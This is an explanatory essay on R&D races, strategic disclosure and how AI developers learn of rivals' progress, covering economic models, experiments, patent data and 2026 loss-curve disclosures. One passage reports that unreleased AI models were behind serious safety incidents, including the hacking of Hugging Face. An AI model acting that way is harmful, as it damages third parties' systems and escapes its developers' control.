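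In Gill's model, a first-stage result is a number between 0 and 1, and the value of the finished product is equally likely to be anything from that number to 1. Suppose the second stage costs 0.4, and each firm earns only 60 percent of its product's value if both finish. A follower with a result of 0.2 can expect a product worth 0.6, which would leave a profit of 0.2 if it had no rival. But if the leader is committed to continuing, the follower would expect to earn only 0.36, a loss of 0.04 after paying for the second stage, so it would quit.

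Now suppose that the follower closes half the gap by reading the leader's results. If the leader publishes a result of 0.4, the follower improves to 0.3. It would still lose 0.01 by continuing, so it quits. But if the leader publishes a result of 0.9, the follower improves to 0.55 and can expect to make 0.065, so it stays. Publishing the better result therefore keeps the follower in the race, even though it shows a larger lead.

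Gill finds that when competition between the finished products is weak and the second stage is moderately expensive, leaders with poor results give up, those with fairly good results publish, and those with very good results keep them secret unless publishing would leak little know-how. If the second stage is cheap and competition isn't too strong, publishing can't deter rivals, so leaders publish nothing.

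Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, give another reason for secrecy, which applies even if no know-how leaks. A follower that learns it is behind may change its method. Suppose firms A and B can develop a product by an old method, which takes five years on average. They can also look for a new method, which takes an average of two and a half years to find and then one more year to produce the product. A has found the new method and B is still looking. If B keeps looking, it has a 14.3 percent chance of winning. If it switches to the old method, it has a 16.7 percent chance, because it might get lucky and finish before A. B switches only if it knows that A has the new method, so A has a reason to hide its discovery.

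A could patent the new method and sell B a license. The race would then end sooner and both firms would save on research. Suppose research costs each firm 10 a year, and B could legally keep using the new method if it had already found it independently. A's expected profits are:

| Prize | A patents and licenses | A keeps the method secret |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81.7 | 77.1 |
| 400 | 331.7 | 334.3 |

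The savings on research don't depend on the size of the prize. But B learns from a patent that it is behind, so it can insist on terms at least as good as its 16.7 percent chance with the old method. That costs A more when the prize is larger. In this example, A prefers secrecy once the prize is more than 29 times the annual cost of research, though the difference in profit is small.

A prior-use defense is a legal protection for independent discovery. Without it, a firm that kept its method secret could lose the right to use that method if its rival patented it first. Kim and Poggi find that firms conceal their discoveries when the prize is large and this defense is strong, and that they patent and license if the defense is weak or the prize is only moderately large.

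### When silence drives a rival out

A leader may also stay silent because silence makes its rival pessimistic. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2016) models two firms that don't know whether the first stage of a project is possible. Research on that stage is costly, and a firm that quits can't return. A firm that solves the first stage can either disclose the solution for a reward, which lets its rival start on the second stage too, or keep the solution secret and work on the second stage alone.

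Suppose there is an even chance that the first stage is possible and, if it is, each firm solves it at a rate of 0.5 a year. After two years without success, a firm that knew only about its own work would put the chance that the stage is possible at 27 percent. If the firm also knew that its rival would have disclosed a solution immediately, the lack of any disclosure would lower its estimate to 12 percent.

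Song and Zhao find one symmetric equilibrium, which has two cutoff dates. A firm that solves the first stage before the first date discloses the solution. A firm that solves it between the two dates keeps it secret, because its rival will soon give up. A firm that still has no solution at the second date quits. So a follower may leave because it thinks the problem is probably impossible, even though its rival has already solved it.

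A follower may also leave because it suspects its rival has secretly succeeded. Both firms can suspect this when neither has made progress. Song and Zhao find that when the first stage is likely to be possible but research is expensive, the fear of being behind can make both firms quit early. The project is then more likely to succeed if only one firm works on it.

Suspicion can also deter followers in Gill's model. When competition between finished products is strong and the second stage is moderately expensive, followers assume that a silent leader is continuing. Those with weak results drop out, and the leader gains nothing by publishing.

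### When firms choose the moment to publish or invest

A firm that keeps its progress secret still has to decide when to file for a patent. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models this decision in a race where each firm's invention improves by random amounts at random times and the first firm to file ends the race. Each firm files once its invention is valuable enough, and the value it requires falls over time because its rival is increasingly likely to file soon.

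Firms would usually file for a patent earlier if each could see how good the other's invention was. Suppose A plans to file when its invention is worth 100. If B sees that A's invention has reached 95, B will file first. A expects this and plans to file at 90, so B files even sooner. When progress is secret, B doesn't know how close A is to filing and has less reason to rush. Hopenhayn and Squintani contrast this gradual shift to earlier filing with Harris and Vickers's race in steps, where a follower quits immediately. They also find that stronger patents can delay filing when research is expensive compared with developing the invention, because the firm has more to gain from improving it first.

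Secrecy can also make firms act sooner. Bai (2022), in *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, assumes that firms can't see when a rival takes the decisive step, such as starting mass production. A firm that is still waiting may therefore have already lost the advantage of being first, whereas in Hopenhayn and Squintani's race it would know that its rival hasn't filed. As a result, firms do less research before they act, and in some cases they do none, even if research is free.

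*Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) studies a race in which each firm may discover that a project will fail. If the project succeeds, the first firm to invest takes the whole return. Suppose success pays 1, investing costs 0.5 and the project starts with a 40 percent chance of being good. If it is bad, each of two firms discovers this at a rate of 0.2 a year. If the firms disclose bad news immediately, the chance that the project is good reaches 50 percent after about a year without any. Both firms then try to invest, and neither expects a profit.

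If firms hide failures, a firm that finds itself first has reason to worry, because its rival may have privately learned that the project is bad. Economists call this a winner's curse. Firms wait longer to be sure, but competition still takes away all their expected profit. Bobtcheff and colleagues conclude that when the firms are alike and the first takes everything, how much they disclose does not affect their combined welfare. A firm known to disclose less than its rival has an advantage.

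News about a rival therefore affects a firm's view of the technology as well as its view of its own position. Bobtcheff and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Krieger, who found that drug companies became more likely to drop a project after a rival using similar technology dropped out. They had one fewer competitor, but also a new reason to doubt that the technology would work.

### Warnings that reveal progress

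A firm may also reveal progress when it has another reason to speak. Ding models an AI laboratory with proof that its system has a dangerous capability. A public warning would help others defend themselves, but it would also suggest to a rival that the laboratory was advanced. One of Ding's motivating cases is Anthropic's disclosure in April 2026 that an unreleased model had found serious flaws in widely used software.

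In Ding's numerical example, 70 percent of laboratories with such proof have reached an important milestone. Speeding up costs the rival 6. The rival gains 10 from speeding up if the laboratory has reached the milestone and nothing otherwise, so it speeds up only if it thinks there is at least a 60 percent chance that the laboratory has reached it.

If every laboratory with proof issued a warning, the rival would speed up every time. When the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3 and any other laboratory loses 1, so advanced laboratories stay silent more often. In equilibrium, 18 percent of advanced laboratories and 28 percent of the others issue a warning. This lowers the chance that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory to exactly 60 percent, and the rival speeds up after 61 percent of warnings.

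Paying laboratories to issue warnings can backfire. In the example, if the value of issuing a warning rises from 4 to 7, more laboratories do so, but the rival speeds up after every warning. The warnings then raise the overall risk of an accident, whereas at 4 they lowered it slightly. If laboratories can also warn defenders confidentially, the rival speeds up after only 8 percent of public warnings. The reduction in accident risk is then more than six times as large, even though confidential warnings give less protection.

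Ding's rival speeds up because it can still catch the leader. Ding notes that if the lead were too large to overcome, news of it would discourage the rival instead. In the 1983 models, even a tiny lead can be impossible to overcome. The same proof of progress could therefore make a rival quit in one race and work harder in another.

### What a leader would have to prove

All these disclosures are verifiable. If a firm makes an unverifiable claim and faces no penalty for lying, its rival has no reason to believe it, because a firm with no breakthrough would also like to discourage its rival and could make the same claim. Gill cites complaints that Microsoft announced software it had not yet developed. Announcements are more believable if firms are penalized for false ones. In a model by Bayus and colleagues that Gill describes, firms face antitrust penalties for missing their announced launch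 dates, so an early date can deter a rival.

In Kocourek's model, a firm can prove that it has reached a milestone but not that it hasn't. When firm A announces its first breakthrough, firm B may secretly have had one too, so A doesn't know whether it is ahead.

A firm can publish a finding to stop anyone else from patenting it, so publication isn't always a sign of strength either. Kocourek cites two papers on disclosure for this purpose. Gill, citing Baker and Mezzetti, reports that one in six of the patents IBM received from 1996 to 2001 cited earlier disclosures in IBM's own technical journal.

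Epsilon-preemption requires much more exact knowledge. In the earlier example with a prize of 100, A's one-week head start kept B out only because both firms knew about it. If progress were secret, A would have to prove how long it had worked, and both firms would have to know that B had worked a week less.

If neither firm knows when the other started, B has no more reason to leave than A does. Each may suspect that it is behind and slow down or quit, but the firm that quits could be the leader.

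## Do people and firms give up when slightly behind?

In laboratory races, most people who are slightly behind keep going and tend to stop only when the gap is large. Evidence from industry is harder to interpret, because a firm that gives up early may leave no sign that it ever competed.

Many of these studies can show only whether followers work less than leaders. To test whether followers quit immediately, researchers need a race in which each player sees how far the other has come and can stop paying at any time. Kassab and Xie set up such a race, based on the 1983 model with delayed news.

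### A race in which followers should quit

Kassab and Xie ran 470 two-person races with 94 participants. The first player to collect 16 points of knowledge won a prize of 20. In each round, both players chose at the same time whether to do nothing, gain one point for 0.2, or gain two points for 0.8. If both did some research, each gained an extra point from the other's work. Players could see what their rival had done in earlier rounds. Each person played ten races, starting level in two, ahead in four and behind in four.

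As in the 1983 model, a player who is two or more points behind should quit at once. This is what followers actually did:

| Points behind | Did nothing | Went slowly | Went fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 18% | 61% |
| 3 | 33% | 21% | 47% |
| 4 | 53% | 16% | 31% |

Followers did nothing 65 percent of the time when they were five points behind, and more than 90 percent of the time when they were six or more points behind.

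These figures probably overstate how much people respond to the size of the gap. A player who gives up when two points behind falls further back as the leader advances, so the same decision to quit is counted again at three, four and five points.

Leaders also competed harder than the theory predicts. When they were two points ahead, they went fast 73 percent of the time, although going slowly would have been enough against a rival who had quit. Most followers two points behind also went fast, so leaders had good reason to protect their lead.

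The followers persisted but rarely won. Players who started two or four points ahead won about 95 percent of the time. The theory predicted the winners well, but not how much the players would spend. In races that began with a two-point gap, pairs lost on average 20 percent of their potential joint profit when both players started near zero, and 10 percent when they started about halfway to the target. The theory predicted no loss in either case.

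One reason to keep going was that a fast round cost the equivalent of only 20 Canadian cents, while the prize was worth 5 dollars. Another is that the case for quitting depends on backward induction, which people find difficult, especially in long games.

Followers' choices matched the prediction more often with practice. In the long races, they matched it 41 percent of the time in sessions that began with those races, and 69 percent in sessions that ended with them. In the short races, the figures were 43 and 47 percent. These figures exclude gaps of one point, where the theory predicts a mixed strategy. Firms with more experience of racing might come closer to the prediction, but the participants were still some way from it after ten races.

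### Followers who slow down

Contrary to Harris and Vickers's multistage theory, leaders in Zizzo's experiment did not try harder than close followers, and the race did not approach a monopoly as the gap widened. Players who were level did invest more near the end, but Zizzo thought this might come from a general tendency to invest more after making progress, which the experiment could not explain. The experiment had only 36 subjects, by Thompson and Kuhn's account, so it could easily have missed a modest difference between leaders and followers.

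Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, studied races with several prizes and no fixed end. In theory, a small change in a race's conditions can decide whether the rivals keep competing or one of them takes a permanent lead and total research falls. In the experiment, subjects reacted much less sharply to these changes, though in most versions one player did tend to become entrenched as the leader.

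Investment was highest when the players were close. In a 2008 version of the paper, Breitmoser and colleagues explain this largely by error, though it might look like a response to rivalry. In their model, people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, and they expect others to make mistakes too.

Errors of this kind would also weaken epsilon-preemption, because leaders would sometimes stall for no good reason and give a follower one step behind some chance of catching up. Followers should then quit more often as the gap grows, with no sharp cutoff. Kassab and Xie's results fit this pattern much better than immediate exit.

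Kassab and Xie also describe two earlier experiments in which a player's position mattered. In a 2018 study by Aghion and colleagues, stronger competition between the firms' products led level players to invest more in research and players who were behind to invest less, which is evidence for the discouragement effect. In a 2005 study by Silipo, based on the 1983 model, players could choose to research together. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the finish.

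### Followers who take more risk

A follower that stays in the race may also become less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analyzed the choices of 338 people who played online in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In each round, a Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and earned more money. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and whoever was further ahead when it ended won a prize of 100.

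A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose all the money earned in the race. The chance of this loss rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In the 60 percent group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing the money.

Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for either of the two hypotheses they had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 percent, and a separate test of players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

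The result in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind was associated with about a third higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This estimate was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out what players had done in the first round. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those further ahead were instead estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

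The rival's last move was a stronger predictor. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were more than 80 percent higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. But these are correlations within a long series of moves and replies, and Fernández Domingos and Han caution against reading them as cause and effect.

Players could not quit, and neither choice cost them money when they made it, so the experiment cannot show whether players who fall behind would quit. Under the rules, only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which made Unsafe choices more attractive to followers who expected to lose. A real firm might have to pay for an accident even if it lost the race.

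### Disk drives and the next generation

Disk drives have attracted several studies, partly because the amount of data that fits on a given area of disk shows which firm is ahead. The firm with the densest drive could take a large share of the market, according to *Is AI like disk drives*, a forum post that discusses Lerner's 1997 study of the industry. Lerner found that firms behind the leader tended to innovate more. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites this study, along with Khanna (1995) and Czarnitzki and Kraft (2004), as evidence that firms that are behind try to catch up.

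Later research on disk drives had similar results. A team including Teo and Barnett found that the technological leaders in one year were less likely to innovate the next year than the firms right behind them. Laggards also survived longer than one would expect in a winner-takes-all race.

But a disk drive maker that lost one race could enter the next one. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* used data from 1977 to 1997 to test a model with several generations of products. When a generation was new, small firms brought their own innovations to market. Once it was mature, leaders tended to stay in front, and small firms licensed their innovations instead. So a follower could give up on the current product and still have a reason to keep doing research. The survival of these firms does not contradict epsilon-preemption, which concerns a single race with a finishing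 line, but it does suggest that the result is a poor guide to an industry in which new prizes keep appearing.

Leaders may also fail to use their advantage. Igami (2013) studied disk drive makers from 1981 to 1998 and estimated that established firms had a strong motive to preempt newcomers and much lower costs of innovating. They still moved later than the newcomers, mainly because new drives would take sales from their older ones, which explained at least 51 percent of the difference in timing. Unlike Gilbert and Newbery's monopolist, a firm that could shut out a rival may therefore be slow to do so when it profits well from its old product.

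### Drug companies and their rivals' spending

A new drug is closer to the single prize in the models. *Racing To Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) uses internal data from ten major drug companies covering more than 17 years. The data break down spending by research program, whereas most earlier studies had only totals for a whole firm or industry. The study covers the discovery of promising drugs but not the clinical trials that follow.

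If firms usually quit when a rival got ahead, we might expect a firm's spending on a program to fall as its rival's rose. If firms instead matched each other's efforts, their spending should rise together. Cockburn and Henderson found only a weak correlation between rivals' spending, and it did not hold up once they allowed for how promising each field was. They also found no relation between unexpected changes in one firm's spending and those in another's.

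They did find that a firm's research was more productive when its rivals' research went well, which they took as a sign that firms were learning from one another. In a winner-take-all race, a rival's success should instead leave less for everyone else to discover. If a leader's results also help the follower, the follower has less reason to quit when it hears about them.

This evidence counts against the simplest picture, in which firms react to each rival's budget, but it does not directly test whether firms give up. Spending on a program depended heavily on the firm's past spending on it, which suggests companies found it costly to change course. A firm that had decided to give up might therefore have taken a long time to wind down its program. Cockburn and Henderson also warn that the theory is hard to test because different assumptions about payoffs, information and spillovers can produce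 almost any pattern of spending.

### Patent races that left a record

Thompson and Kuhn looked for races across the whole US patent system. They searched more than four million documents from patent examiners for cases in which one application had blocked claims in another. They counted a pair as a race if the two firms had filed within 18 months of each other.

By this measure, 10 to 11 percent of patents were in races. The share was 15.7 percent in computing and 4.9 percent in biotechnology. About 33 percent of the losers abandoned their applications, compared with about 12 percent of the winners. The other two thirds of losers still got a narrower patent. Winners later did 14 percent more related research than losers. Winning a single race made no detectable difference to a company's overall research spending or profits, since large firms win and lose many races.

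These figures show how firms respond to losing, not how they respond to being slightly behind. By the time an examiner rejects a claim, both firms have done the research and filed. The 18-month limit also selects races in which the later firm could not yet have read the earlier application. Epsilon-preemption applies to firms that can see each other's progress, so it does not predict that either of these firms would have quit.

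The larger problem is that a rival who drops out early never files an application. Thompson and Kuhn acknowledge that their method misses such cases. They point out that if a slight lead always ended the race, they would have found no races at all. Their data therefore rule out that possibility, but don't show how often a slight lead does end a race. About ten of every 100 patents are in races. A second firm might have started to pursue 40 of the other 90 and then given up, or it might have pursued none of them, and the records would look the same. The records also miss some firms that do file, because an application abandoned before publication stays secret permanently.

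Biotechnology has a low share of patent races. In IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020), Thompson suggests that biotechnology firms may avoid races by buying competitors or leaving a research area, so that they don't pay for expensive medical trials and end up without a patent. That could be the kind of early exit the theory predicts. But biotechnology may also have fewer firms working on the same problem, and it is impossible to tell from patent records alone which explanation is right.

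In the laboratory, researchers can set the starting positions and record every decision to stop, including any made in the first round. In the field, they can look for indirect evidence, such as signs that the firm or scientist who finished rushed the work. If a small lead had driven everyone else out, the leader would have had no reason to rush.

Hill and Stein, in *Race to the Bottom*, studied competition among structural biologists, who race to publish first. In their model, a scientist who spends longer on a project improves it but is more likely to be beaten to publication. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so scientists rush them and do lower-quality work. Hill and Stein found this pattern in their data. Scientists on the most promising projects were evidently still worried about rivals, although they may have known too little about one another's progress for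 a slight lead to make anyone quit.

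## How much can AI developers see of one another's progress?

AI developers can test a rival's product on the day it comes out. They usually learn about its internal models, which it may be using but has not released, weeks or months late. They can see much of what a rival spends on chips and buildings but very little of how it does its research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic concedes that the world can't see what goes on inside companies like it.

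### Chips, buildings and staff

A large AI data centre needs land, permits and a lot of electricity, and satellites can photograph it during construction. Rivals can therefore often see new capacity coming months before it is in use. Job advertisements and online profiles give a rougher idea of whom a company is hiring.

Spending takes longer to show. Anthropic became a listed company in 2026, and listed companies in the United States generally have about 45 days after a quarter ends to file their accounts. Money therefore shows up in the quarterly total about six weeks to four and a half months after it is spent, depending on when in the quarter it was spent.

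Outsiders can't tell from these totals what the company used its chips for. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December 2026 that people tend to overestimate the computing power behind its models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most of the improvement came from better algorithms, so a rival that judged Anthropic's models by the size of its data centres could have been badly wrong. Outsiders can't work out from photographs how Anthropic divides its computing power, but the company now proposes to publish this information.

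### What anyone can test

Once a model is on sale, a rival's engineers can run whatever tests they like on it. Outside groups also publish test results. The nonprofit METR, for example, tests public models on abilities that matter for AI research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that these abilities were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

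Public test scores can still understate how far one model trails another. The forum post *how far behind are open models* compared models that anyone can download with those that companies keep on their own servers. The gap between them was almost twice as large on tests with private questions as on public tests.

Rivals in a research race would most like to know how much a model helps its own developer, but benchmarks are a poor guide to this. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates implied that models could handle tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures showed, and 41 times as long as Google's showed.

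A released product can also surprise a rival that already has the technology. In December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google had built a similar chatbot, LaMDA, but kept it from most of the public. Google seems to have been surprised by how many people wanted to use a chatbot.

### Models kept inside the company

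Mills (2026) reported for Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. The story, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates.

Outsiders sometimes see what an unreleased model has done before they can use it. An Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from an unreleased version of Claude, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems. Mills also attributes some of the industry's worst safety incidents to unreleased models, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A proof or a break-in shows that a model can do at least that much, but not what else it can do or how long the company has had it.

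Two disclosures in late 2026 make it possible to estimate the delay. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a curve showing the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, including one internal model. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied with the same kind of curve for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and noted that AI companies rarely share this information.

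Kaplan also published scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. 机器之心 lists the figures:

| Anthropic model | Date | Index score | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (public) | June 2026 | 169.9 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 (public) | August 2026 | 174.6 | 0.248 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 175.8 | 0.238 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 181.8 | 0.231 |
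| Fable 5.2 (public) | November 2026 | 179.4 | 0.237 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 186.3 | 0.225 |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release of Fable 5.2 on November 9. The August internal model scored lower than Fable 5.2, and the September one scored higher. Judging by these scores, Anthropic first had a model as capable as Fable 5.2 in August or September, between 40 and 100 days before the public did.

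The November internal model was 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2. Anthropic's best public score had risen 9.5 points in the five months since June. At that pace, the public would wait about three and a half months for a model as good as the one Anthropic was already using.

OpenAI's figures suggest a similar delay. Its internal model had a loss of 0.732, against 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, its best public model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra and Denain (2026), estimates that the loss of OpenAI's models has been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. The internal model was therefore a little over two months ahead of the public one.

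Models now improve much more in two months than they used to. Cotra and Denain estimate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. At that pace, the gap in loss between the internal model and the public one would have taken about 16 months to develop.

Companies sometimes announce a model well before most people can use it. In April 2026, Anthropic described what Claude Mythos Preview could do in cybersecurity but gave access only to selected organizations. Fable 5, which had the same pretraining loss, came out in June. Rivals therefore knew roughly how far Anthropic had progressed about two months before that release.

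The delay could also become much longer. Mills describes a debate at both companies about whether to keep their best models for internal use instead of releasing them. If they did, a rival that relies on testing public products would never see those models.

### What a rival could learn from the two curves

Publishing OpenAI's losses "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", Pachocki wrote, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Pachocki thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing them anyway.

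OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures give a clearer picture of each company's pace than of which company is ahead. OpenAI measured its losses on its own computer code, and Anthropic's figures are on a different scale, so nobody can tell who leads by comparing 0.732 with 0.225. Kaplan's charts give index scores for OpenAI's public models, with GPT-6.2 Astra at 176.4, but Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the configuration sold to the public. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic had no score for OpenAI's internal model. Neither company could therefore tell from the two disclosures whose internal model was better.

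Loss also doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137, so a rival that saw only the losses would have ranked it ahead of o3.

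A company that wanted to hide a lead could also make its model's loss look worse. Kaplan describes several ways to do this without hurting the finished product, such as changing the settings used at the end of pretraining. Customers don't buy a model for its loss, so the company would give up almost nothing. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) also warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could game the measure.

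Companies reveal their schedules too. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and safety research. Rivals seldom learn so directly when a competitor will slow down.

### Research methods

Developers guard their methods more closely than their results. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

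Rivals could still learn from the conclusions that Anthropic had sped up, but not how. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible readings, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it.

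A risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026 also relied substantially on evidence the public can't see, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. This evidence included internal tests of AI research ability and a staff survey, both of which the report only summarized.

Even a broad fact about methods can take most of a year to become public. In February 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall about seven times faster. Rivals could test each new model as it appeared, but OpenAI didn't disclose until November how much its pretraining had improved, and its curve doesn't show what it had changed.

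### Staff, papers and leaks

Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired a group of researchers from OpenAI for its new AI laboratory. California, where several of the largest developers are based, does not enforce most contracts that stop people from working for a competitor. Trade-secret law still forbids departing researchers to take files or pass on confidential designs, but they can hardly forget which ideas failed. A new employee can save a rival months of work without revealing anything that a court would recognize as a secret.

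The first reasoning models show how leaks, products and papers each reveal a different part of a method. In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI had a project called Q\*, which some staff saw as a breakthrough. Reuters later linked the project to the work behind o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 but hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar abilities, along with a paper describing its training.

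Rivals learned from the Q\* leak that OpenAI had something, but they couldn't test it for another ten months. OpenAI's preview then showed that the approach worked, and within about four months, fourteen months after the leak, DeepSeek had published a method of its own.

Rivals can also train their own models on a released model's answers, a practice called distillation. Distillation can copy some of the model's abilities without revealing how its developer produced them, and it can't begin until the rival has access to the model.

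### What the law makes developers report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the European Union's AI Act both require large developers to report on their most powerful models. Most of the reports that could reveal a model before its release go to officials:

| Duty | Who learns of it |
|---|---|
| California: publish a safety framework | Everyone, though developers may remove trade secrets |
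| California: publish a report when releasing a new frontier model | Everyone, but only at release |
| California: send regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use | The state's emergency services office |
| California: report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | The same office, which later publishes anonymized summaries |
| EU: give notice within two weeks that a model has crossed the computing threshold, or will | The European Commission, which is to publish a list of such models |
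| EU: provide technical documents on request and report serious incidents | Regulators |
| EU: summarize the data used for training | Everyone, once the model is on the market |

The California rule on internal use most directly covers what rivals can't see, but only the state receives the information. The Commission's list could give rivals some notice if it named a model before release, but they would learn little from it about what the model can do.

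Many models may also fall outside the California rules. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below that. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵, which the EU already uses.

Rivals might learn more from outside evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of staff. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could use such evaluators to show each other their progress before release. But METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that an evaluator who sees a great deal can be allowed to publish only a little of it.

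### How long each kind of news takes

| What a rival wants to know | Likely delay | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | None for large buildings; six weeks to four and a half months for total spending | Little is public about how companies divide their computing power |
| Released capability | Days to a few weeks | Benchmarks may not reflect useful work |
| Internal models | Six weeks to four months, or a few weeks if the company publishes a measure | The estimate rests on two companies over a few months |
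| Research methods | Four months after release to more than a year after the first success, if ever | The range rests mainly on one case, and successful secrets leave no record |

The range for internal models could be too short for other developers. Google had not published a comparable curve by early December 2026, and commentators were calling on it to do so. Anthropic and OpenAI may also have internal models that they left off their charts.

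All these delays may overstate how long rivals take to learn of each other's progress. They measure how long it took before the public could find something out, and a competitor may hear sooner from a new employee, a shared supplier or a friend. Companies have no reason to publish what they know about each other, so the public record can't show how much sooner rivals find out.

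## Does a small lead drive AI developers out of the race?

A small lead has not driven the main AI developers out of the race. Several of today's competitors started in 2023, when OpenAI was well ahead, and some companies have kept training new models while half a year or more behind. In the economic models, a slight lead ends a race only if there is one prize, there is room for only one firm, and the leader can ensure it stays ahead. Rivals must also see each other's progress, and AI developers see only part of it.

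### One prize or many

In September 2026, the research firm Rhodium Group estimated what the leading American and Chinese AI developers would earn in a year at their current monthly rates. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) gives the figures as $65 billion for Anthropic, $40 billion for OpenAI and about $10 billion for six Chinese developers together. Anthropic therefore had about 56 percent of the total. OpenAI, in second place, had about 35 percent, which is more than the loser of a patent race usually gets. These figures leave out Google, Meta and xAI, which also compete.

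The smaller followers don't earn enough from sales to fund themselves. For every $100 in sales in the first half of 2026, the Chinese developer MiniMax had about $18 left after direct costs and spent $250 on research, according to 虎嗅网's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026). Investors cover the difference. They value DeepSeek at $163 for each dollar of its yearly revenue, compared with $21 for Anthropic. They evidently expect DeepSeek to grow, but the valuation doesn't show whether they expect it to overtake the leaders or to do well without catching up.

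Many followers also give up part of their potential revenue by releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On August 26, 2026, the Chinese developer Zhipu released one such model, GLM 5.3 Flash, and offered it on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. A day later, 12 other companies were selling access to it. Within 20 days, Zhipu's share of the model's use on OpenRouter fell from 88 to 22 percent, according to 张 in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*. DeepSeek receives only about 8 percent of what customers spend on its models.

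A more basic objection is that AI development has no finishing line. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that a military lead in AI would be temporary because rivals would soon copy it. The only lasting way to win would be to use the lead to disable the rival for good, which they consider a war of domination rather than a race. In business, they argue that customers can easily switch to a better or cheaper model because they see few network effects, the advantages a product gains from having more users.

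If they are right, AI looks less like a patent race than like Hörner's perpetual race, in which a follower invests to regain the lead. Some developers may also have different goals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) raises the possibility that Chinese developers are aiming for cheap models instead of the most capable ones.

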